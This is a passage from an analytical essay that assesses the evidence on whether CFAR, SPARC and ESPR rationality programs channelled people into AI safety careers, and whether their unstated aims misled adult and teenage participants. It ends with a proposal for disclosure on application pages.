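He did include four tests of reasoning errors and found no sign of improvement, but the tests were weak. To stop people from benefiting from seeing a question twice, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left so few answers that on three of the four tests he could not detect the error even before the workshop. The fourth was a logic puzzle, which 34 percent answered correctly before the workshop and 43 percent afterwards. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance.

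The study also had no control group. Keys said it would have been expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. He offered indirect evidence that participants would not have improved as much on their own. For instance, people who took the later survey after 15 months had not improved more than those who took it after six. A small randomized trial that CFAR ran in 2012 also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence in their ability to solve problems, so the study's findings on those two measures are somewhat more secure than the others.

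People may also have learned at the workshop which answers sounded best. Keys thought this was most likely for the questions about planning for obstacles and using one's emotions, since CFAR taught both. These questions contributed to the two largest effects in the table.

The 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers would have been a better test for a funder interested in AI, but CFAR had trouble assessing whether it made participants think more carefully about AI's effects.

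According to the CFAR case studies, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output came from the personal effectiveness its staff had gained from CFAR. Soares was guessing, and he was talking about effectiveness in general. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so if he was right, CFAR's training of people already in the field added about half a researcher's work, which was worth less to MIRI than one additional recruit.

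CFAR's participants probably became somewhat happier and better organized. No one yet knows whether they became better judges of evidence, which was close to what Habryka valued most.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of people in the field

Between September and November 2020, several months after its exit grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about what had led them towards "longtermist priority work" and helped them do it well. This category includes AI safety but is broader. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people whom it or its advisors knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. He thought that most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, roughly when Open Philanthropy was funding CFAR.

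The survey asked the same basic question in several ways, and CFAR's ranking depended on the method. Rose placed it with OpenAI and LessWrong in a "second tier" of influences that scored near the top on some measures but much lower on others. The influences that scored well on nearly all measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, local and university EA groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

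For one measure, respondents listed the four factors in their lives that had most increased their expected positive impact. They could name anything, including their families or their schooling. Open Philanthropy reported that fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, or under 8 percent, named CFAR. Answers varied so much that CFAR still ranked fourth among the specific organizations, people, writings and forums they named.

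Open Philanthropy's survey is the best evidence that CFAR mattered to people other than those it had chosen to write about, but it has serious weaknesses as a measure of recruitment. The question covered anything that had increased a person's impact, so "CFAR" could refer to a career change, a useful technique or a friendship. When respondents named a program that CFAR ran jointly with MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave each organization half the credit, a ratio that Anna Salamon had recommended, so some of CFAR's score came from workshops openly about AI. According to Open Philanthropy, leaders of several organizations in the survey, including CFAR, also advised on its design.

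Rose described the results as "primarily data about success stories". The survey missed most people who lost interest in the field after attending a workshop or were put off by the workshop itself. Respondents reported negative reactions more often to organizations and writings associated with rationalist ideas than to others, which hints that such people existed. Rose noted exceptions but did not say whether CFAR was one.

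Open Philanthropy did not adjust these results for cost or the number of people each influence reached. CFAR had only about a thousand alumni, while a popular website or book can reach far more people. CFAR may therefore have had a large effect per participant even though its total effect was smaller than that of 80,000 Hours. The comparison per dollar is less clear.

### The missing figures for the camps

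There appears to be no comparable count of careers for SPARC or ESPR, although the two camps and the nonprofit behind ESPR received most of the money. The 13 people in CFAR's 2017 table who worked with CFAR or the camps were adults who had joined as staff or collaborators, not teenage students who later took up AI safety careers.

Neither camp is in Rose's two tiers. Their absence is weak evidence about them, because they taught only a few dozen students a year and many of those students were too young to have careers in 2020. A 16-year-old who attended EuroSPARC in 2016 would have been about 20 at the time of the survey. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, because it feared that a full ranking would damage low-scoring organizations' reputations more than the evidence justified.

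*Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* mentions informally that its author knew "a decent number" of alumni of the two camps who had gone on to work directly on important causes. It gives no figure and does not cover how many of these alumni worked on AI or what they would have done without the camps.

The survey does give some support to the general idea of reaching people early. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27 percent had heard of them by 18, according to Open Philanthropy. On average, they said the best age to hear of them would have been about 16. Many wished they had known about the ideas before choosing what to study at university. Rose suspected that some remembered their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they had been, but still thought the answers made high school outreach look more promising.

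The respondents had all ended up in the field, so they were bound to think an earlier introduction would have suited them. The survey could not include people who heard the ideas at 16 and did nothing with them. Open Philanthropy made its largest grants to ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship about a year and a half later. Results like these may have encouraged it, but it had no published evidence that the camps themselves changed students' careers.

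### Cheaper routes

A funder could reach teenagers much more cheaply through school workshops than by flying them to a camp. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) tried this in 2018, mostly around Vancouver. *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* (Bullock and Low, 2019) reported that the group had presented 106 workshops to 2,580 participants at 40 institutions, most of them high schools. Interest was strong at first, but the group struggled to keep students engaged over the long term and suspended the workshops in 2019.

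This is some evidence for the camps' more expensive model of spending many days with a few carefully chosen students. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* also treats selection as important. It compares the camps with EA groups at top universities, whose members have passed a demanding admissions process.

University groups are a cheap alternative to the camps, since students do much of the work. Rose found that groups at just four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that respondents attributed to all EA groups. The success of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings also suggests that many people can take up these ideas from a book or a website. Some people may have read a book first and attended a workshop later, so the routes may overlap. The survey cannot show whether the people who credited CFAR would have gone as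 far with only reading and a student group.

### Where the talent money went next

By 2025, Open Philanthropy was funding programs that prepared people much more directly for technical jobs. In January 2025 it recommended £845,790, or about $1,037,000, for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which it had also supported in July 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation that ARENA helps talented people learn machine learning engineering "for the purpose of contributing directly to AI alignment in technical roles". ARENA thus received slightly more in one year than CFAR had received in 2016 to cover two years.

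ARENA prepares people for AI safety careers more directly than a rationality workshop does, because its participants know what they are training for and learn skills that an employer can test. It also gives them the machine learning experience that Open Philanthropy had feared CFAR's recruits would lack. However, it depends on other organizations and writers to interest people in alignment first. Open Philanthropy's database lists the ARENA grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", the same heading it now uses for the old CFAR grants, so the funder regards both as ways of building the field.

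The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has recently said more about a shortage of people to investigate grants. Its staff have said publicly that they hire some generalists straight out of university, and that many bright applicants who want to do good lack other traits the job requires. They did not mention rationality training, either as a way to develop such people or as something that had failed to do so.

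Zvi Mowshowitz, who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had again given low priority to "all meta-level activities and talent development" (thezvi, 2025). He saw plenty of good work that needed money directly, and he expected other recommenders to favor talent programs. In 2021 he had struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. He acknowledged the counterargument that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have a great deal of money to give away, so it would be useful to have more people and projects for them to fund.

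Neither Open Philanthropy, in explaining the ARENA grant, nor Mowshowitz, in his post, connects these choices with the record of rationality programs. Mowshowitz sits on CFAR's board, so he would be unlikely to criticize that record. His first choice for donations was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley for the rationality community. Open Philanthropy also gave Lightcone $7.5 million in 2022 and 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, about three times its total general support for CFAR. Open Philanthropy was therefore still funding the rationality community's infrastructure well after it had stopped funding CFAR's workshops.

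The newer talent programs did not have clearly better evidence either. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticizes BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, for claiming that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months without defining the term or saying how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, another training program, reported that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it published that figure only in posts meant to attract applicants. CFAR's 2017 study had many faults, but it at least published its criteria and the number of alumni it started with.

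## Whether participants were misled

A program that sent people into AI safety could still have misled them about why it invited them. The table compares what each funder published with what the program told funders and participants. It draws only on public documents, so a program may have told participants more in letters or in person.

| Program | What the funder published | What the program told funders | What it told participants |
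|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR's general workshops, 2012–2016 | Links with effective altruism, and talent for causes such as AI risk (2016) | It would point competent people at important problems and improve their skills | Better reasoning and decisions, with little sign of AI after the first camps |
| CFAR's general workshops, 2017–2020 | Links with effective altruism, leading to better careers | Better reasoning, and recruits for high-impact careers, "especially AI safety" (2019) | A focus on AI safety, in public posts; what applicants heard directly is unknown |
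| SPARC, 2015–2017 | Awareness of effective altruism and AI risk | More thoughtful AI researchers, with AI safety as a leading career option | Unknown |
| SPARC, 2024–2026 | No aim, in the 2024 exit grant | A broad curriculum, including safety-oriented "AI literacy" | Quantitative skills and personal growth, with no mention of AI on the home page |
| ESPR, 2017–2022 | Students oriented to high-impact problems; later, a community working on global catastrophic risks | Unknown | Quantitative skills and practical techniques, with AI safety among the topics (2021) |
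| ESPR, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Good thinking and decisions, with sessions on AI; the funder's name |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | General support for MIRI, as part of work on AI risk | Recruitment to AI safety organizations | Better thinking about AI risk, with no mention of hiring on the application page |
| Atlas Fellowship | "Highly impactful careers" and a larger community working on global catastrophic risks | Unknown | A scholarship for students interested in "science, philosophy, and the future"; the funder's name |

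### Four kinds of difference

Accounts written for different readers can differ in at least four ways:

- The funder wants something that the program does not. The trading firms that sponsor SPARC may hope to meet future employees there, even if nobody who runs the camp cares whom its students work for.
- The program has an aim of its own that it does not announce.
- The aim influences whom the program admits or what it teaches.
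- Participants would have stayed away, or come with more caution, if they had known.

Philosophers disagree about when silence counts as deception. Thomas Carson, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), separates deceiving people from merely withholding information, but says silence can become deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide the information. A shopkeeper need not tell customers that the shop next door is cheaper, but a financial adviser who hides a commission deceives the client.

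By this standard, a program does not mislead anyone just because its funder has separate hopes. An unannounced aim may also be harmless. If a statistics teacher privately hopes her students will become vegetarians but never acts on it, the students have no grounds for complaint. They would have grounds if she admitted only applicants who seemed likely to give up meat, because people reasonably expect a course description to cover what the course teaches and, at least roughly, whom it is for.

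A program clearly misleads participants when it conceals an aim, acts on it in ways that affect them, and has good reason to think that many of them would want to know. It is not enough that participants would have chosen differently had they known. Someone might avoid a course because of how the instructor votes, but the instructor has no duty to reveal it.

### How CFAR and SPARC compare

CFAR shared its funder's aim, so its case does not fit the first kind of difference. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that CFAR planned to use part of the grant for workshops that would introduce people to effective altruism, "with the goal that some participants will make career plan changes". CFAR's staff reviewed this statement before publication. CFAR also seems to have cared more about AI safety in particular than Open Philanthropy did.

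There is good evidence that CFAR had an unannounced aim between the first camps and December 2016. There is also evidence that this aim affected participants, since Salamon has said that it influenced the curriculum and whom she admitted. The evidence that participants would have chosen differently had they known is much weaker. It comes mainly from the May 2016 attendee who had liked CFAR's apparent distance from MIRI, and even that person knew of the connection. CFAR therefore probably misled some participants about its purpose in those years, but nobody knows how many of them would have minded.

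The lawyer who criticized the new focus in 2016 had once looked forward to "rationalist tycoons, rationalist Olympians", mayors and DJs. He wrote under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that, five years after his minicamp, he saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes. He had plainly understood rationality training as a project for every walk of life. But CFAR had not promised him such successes, and his disappointment does not show that it deceived him.

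From December 2016, CFAR had a new mission statement on its website and posts on LessWrong. Later applicants therefore had a fair chance to learn that it was interested in AI safety, but not how much that interest counted in admissions.

SPARC's organizers also had an aim of their own, as their 2015 proposal shows. AI safety was on the timetable in 2016 and 2017 and is again now. But the organizers mention neither AI nor the camp's funders on their home pages for 2024 and 2026.

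However, the home page leaves out much besides AI. According to SPARC's 2026 appeal on Manifund, a former trader at the trading firm Jane Street teaches the class on markets, and guests have come from the hedge fund Citadel and the payments company Stripe. The home page mentions none of this. It is vague about nearly everything, which makes it less likely that SPARC singled out AI safety for omission.

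There is also no evidence that SPARC favored applicants for their interest in AI. It visibly selects for ability in mathematics and science, and three of the students mentioned in the appeal had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No former student has said publicly that they would have declined a place. The evidence therefore supports the charge that SPARC described itself incompletely, but not yet that it deceived participants.

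ESPR deserves less criticism because it has told applicants about AI safety. In *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*, the organizers listed it as a topic and said they wanted to run camps that they "would have enjoyed and benefited from as teenagers". They did not mention Open Philanthropy's hope of turning students towards particular problems, but a student who read the list of topics could at least ask why AI safety was on it.

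### The case for the programs

Defenders of the programs can point to the grant pages, where Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grants. Staff of the grantee or its fiscal sponsor usually read these pages before publication, and people who want to deceive the public do not normally approve a public account of their aims.

Participants also thought the skills they learned were real. Chen wrote that many students who had attended both SPARC and MOP, the training camp for the American olympiad team, felt they had learned more from SPARC. Even the disappointed lawyer called it "undeniable" that rationality training could help awkward young engineers build a social life and become 10 to 20 percent more productive. He offered no data, but he was arguing against CFAR and had no reason to flatter it.

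Funders of education commonly have a further purpose. Governments pay for science lessons to produce engineers, companies sponsor competitions to find employees, and churches run schools partly in the hope of gaining believers. Few people think physics teachers should start the year by telling students about the government's workforce plans.

Finally, the programs left participants free to do as they liked. Davey reported that SPARC alumni had founded a company that made spreadsheets for finance and were running a "hacker house" with people in Silicon Valley. ESPR lists composing music and writing science fiction, as well as researching AI, among the activities of its nearly 400 alumni. SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, called exposing students to ideas without pushing them "a healthier way to do mentorship".

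A philosophical account of manipulation strengthens this defense. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues roughly that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the influencer considers ideal. A salesman manipulates a customer if he makes her panic about a risk he knows is trivial, but not if he warns her about a risk he sincerely believes is serious and gives the reasons that persuade him. Salamon put Bayes' theorem in the curriculum because she thought people needed it to judge the argument about AI correctly, so on Noggle's account she was teaching them, whatever else she hoped it would lead to.

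Most of this defense is consistent with the record, but the first part is weaker than it seems. The May 2016 attendee could not have read Open Philanthropy's reasons for a grant it made in July, and earlier participants had even less information. SPARC's home page does not name a funder, so a student would not know whose grant pages to look for. The pages are good evidence against a conspiracy, but they did little to inform participants.

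The comparison with ordinary education is also weaker for CFAR than for most schools. A ministry that wants more engineers rarely chooses the students itself, whereas some of the people who chose and taught CFAR's participants held the further aim themselves. Nobody was bound to a career, but the purpose was for some participants to change their plans willingly, and their freedom to refuse doesn't show whether they knew that anyone was encouraging them to do so.

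### Why habits of thought call for more trust

The critics' best argument is that a rationality instructor tries to change the habits of thought that students already use to check what, for example, a physics teacher tells them. Students may afterwards judge the instructor's other opinions by standards they learned from the same person.

*Guided Mental Change Requires High Trust*, a LessWrong post from October 2017, makes a related argument from inside the community. The post is mostly about the forum's design but uses CFAR as an example. The author wrote that really changing one's mind is hard, and also dangerous because some people make their living by getting others to change their minds in harmful ways. Most people are therefore on guard against anyone who offers to help, and the author thought they were right to be.

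The author used this to explain why CFAR's techniques seemed to work in person but not over the internet. CFAR's staff appeared to think the online versions needed better instructions. The author thought they needed readers' trust, because to an outsider the techniques looked like a strange and laborious practice promoted by "secretive private sector psychologists". At a workshop, instructors can use their charisma and physical presence, and participants have already set aside the time and paid a lot of money. Online readers would first want to know "Not 'how this' but 'why this'", meaning what the technique was for.

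The author offered no data and was not accusing CFAR of deceiving anyone. But if the explanation is right, the conditions that make people willing to try a strange exercise at a workshop also make them less guarded about everything else they hear that week. Participants who come to trust an instructor in this way are more entitled to know what the instructor is hoping for than readers of a web page are.

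There is a little evidence that people in the community around CFAR deferred to others about AI. Lauren Lee, the former CFAR instructor, wrote in an application published by the Long-Term Future Fund that most people in the Bay Area's AI risk community seemed to make "model-free" decisions, relying on others to tell them what to do and why. She admitted to having done the same. She was asking for money to work on this problem, among others, so she had some reason to emphasize it, and she was describing the whole community rather than CFAR's participants. Still, if she was right, training in independent thought had not stopped many people close to it from relying on others' judgment.

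Salamon's standard in 2016 was that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if people knew how it worked. This fits the concern better than Noggle's account does, because a sincere zealot can pass Noggle's test. Salamon also wanted workshops that "good people of varied initial views" would still want to attend after reflection, and a zealot's workshops would probably not meet that standard.

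CFAR's lessons mostly pass her first test. Its public image before December 2016, which had reassured the May attendee, does worse.

Admissions are a harder case. If applicants knew that an interest in AI safety would help them, some would pretend to have one, making the criterion less effective. Taken literally, Salamon's test would rule out any selection process that applicants can game, including a job interview with unannounced questions. It is more sensible to ask CFAR to disclose that it considers applicants' likely usefulness to AI safety, but not how it judges this. Rejected applicants would then know that the decision might have nothing to do with their ability, and those admitted would know that CFAR had chosen the other participants partly with AI safety in mind.

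The record is also poorest here. For the general workshops, the main evidence is Salamon's own recollection, though CFAR also reduced fees for people likely to contribute to the long-term future, which supports it.

### Teenagers

Adults annoyed by a workshop's hidden purpose can leave, complain online or stop donating, as some of CFAR's supporters did. A sixteen-year-old at a residential camp has fewer options, and a parent has usually had to judge the camp from its website.

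ESPR tells parents more than SPARC does on its home page. In its FAQ, ESPR names the organization that runs the camp and the foundation that pays for it. In a section for parents, it says that a staff member will meet every minor at the airport and that some of the team are trained in first aid and crisis intervention. But that section is about safety and travel, so parents who want to know what the organizers or the funder hope their child will do afterwards would have to ask, though ESPR does invite them to raise concerns.

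Parents and teachers may be less likely to ask what a camp is for when parents don't have to pay and teachers don't have to write recommendation letters. When Chen encouraged students to apply to SPARC for 2016, he pointed out that it was free and required no letters. Both policies remove obstacles for students, especially poorer students and those at schools with unhelpful teachers.

Pressure is harder to assess than disclosure. ESPR has about a dozen staff for 30 students, many of whom may never have traveled abroad alone before. Zhang said the culture mattered more than the classes in SPARC's efforts to correct biases, and students living in that culture can't avoid it as easily as they can skip a class. SPARC's optional classes were full in 2017. Davey attributed this to students' appreciation of the culture, which is probably right, though a teenager might also go because everyone else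 is going.

The camps can influence large decisions. Chen said SPARC had made him more willing to take unconventional paths, and his example was "essentially dropping out of high school" to train for the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was glad of it, and it had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that a student could connect a short camp with a choice most parents would want to discuss first.

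Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund recognized the problem when he recommended giving novels to olympiad contestants. He valued the contestants partly for being "young and highly flexible", but that also makes teenagers easy to influence unfairly. The argument for reaching them early should therefore include his caution about respecting minors' autonomy.

The olympiads' organizers, whom he trusted to protect the students, had experience with minors and no stake in whether anyone took up AI safety. But at a camp with its own views about careers, the people who hope to influence the students are also responsible for protecting them from undue influence. So the camps have a reason to tell parents more than an adult workshop would tell its participants.

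Habryka had also visited several SPARC events and found the culture "very healthy in a broad sense", with students who were altruistic, ambitious and eager to help one another. This is reassuring about how the students treated each other, but it is weaker evidence about whether they felt pressured, because Habryka was an adult guest who shared many of the organizers' aims, and a student with doubts might not have confided in him.

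Nothing in the public record shows that SPARC or ESPR pressed a student towards AI safety. Zhang's policy of exposing students to ideas without pushing them is right if the staff follow it. The evidence supports a narrower complaint. The organizers and their funders hoped to affect what teenagers did with their lives, and SPARC's home page does not tell parents enough to discuss that hope with their children.

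### What adequate disclosure would contain

The application page should state who pays for the program and what they hope it will achieve, what further aims the organizers have, whether those aims affect admission or the timetable, and whether anyone present may be assessing participants for a job. These facts would be enough for applicants, who do not need the grant page itself. A camp for minors should repeat them in its information for parents.

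Staff who disagree about a program's purpose, as CFAR's did, could still say that some of them hope for a particular result. One reader commenting on CFAR's new focus in 2016 thought it was a bad idea for staff to pretend to have no views or for an organization to hide its own, but also wanted organizations to avoid unnecessary official positions. A program can meet both concerns by disclosing the aims that affect participants and taking no official position on its staff's other opinions.

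A program that disclosed its purpose would lose some applicants, perhaps including the May attendee, though the openly AI-focused workshops still went ahead. Losing applicants this way would also show the program that its purpose mattered to them.

Two sentences on the application page for CFAR's general workshops in 2016 would have covered most of this: "We teach general reasoning skills, and we also hope some participants will go on to work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and we consider this when deciding whom to admit. Our largest funder hopes our workshops will draw people into effective altruism, but you are welcome to disagree with us about both, and we will not treat you differently if you do."
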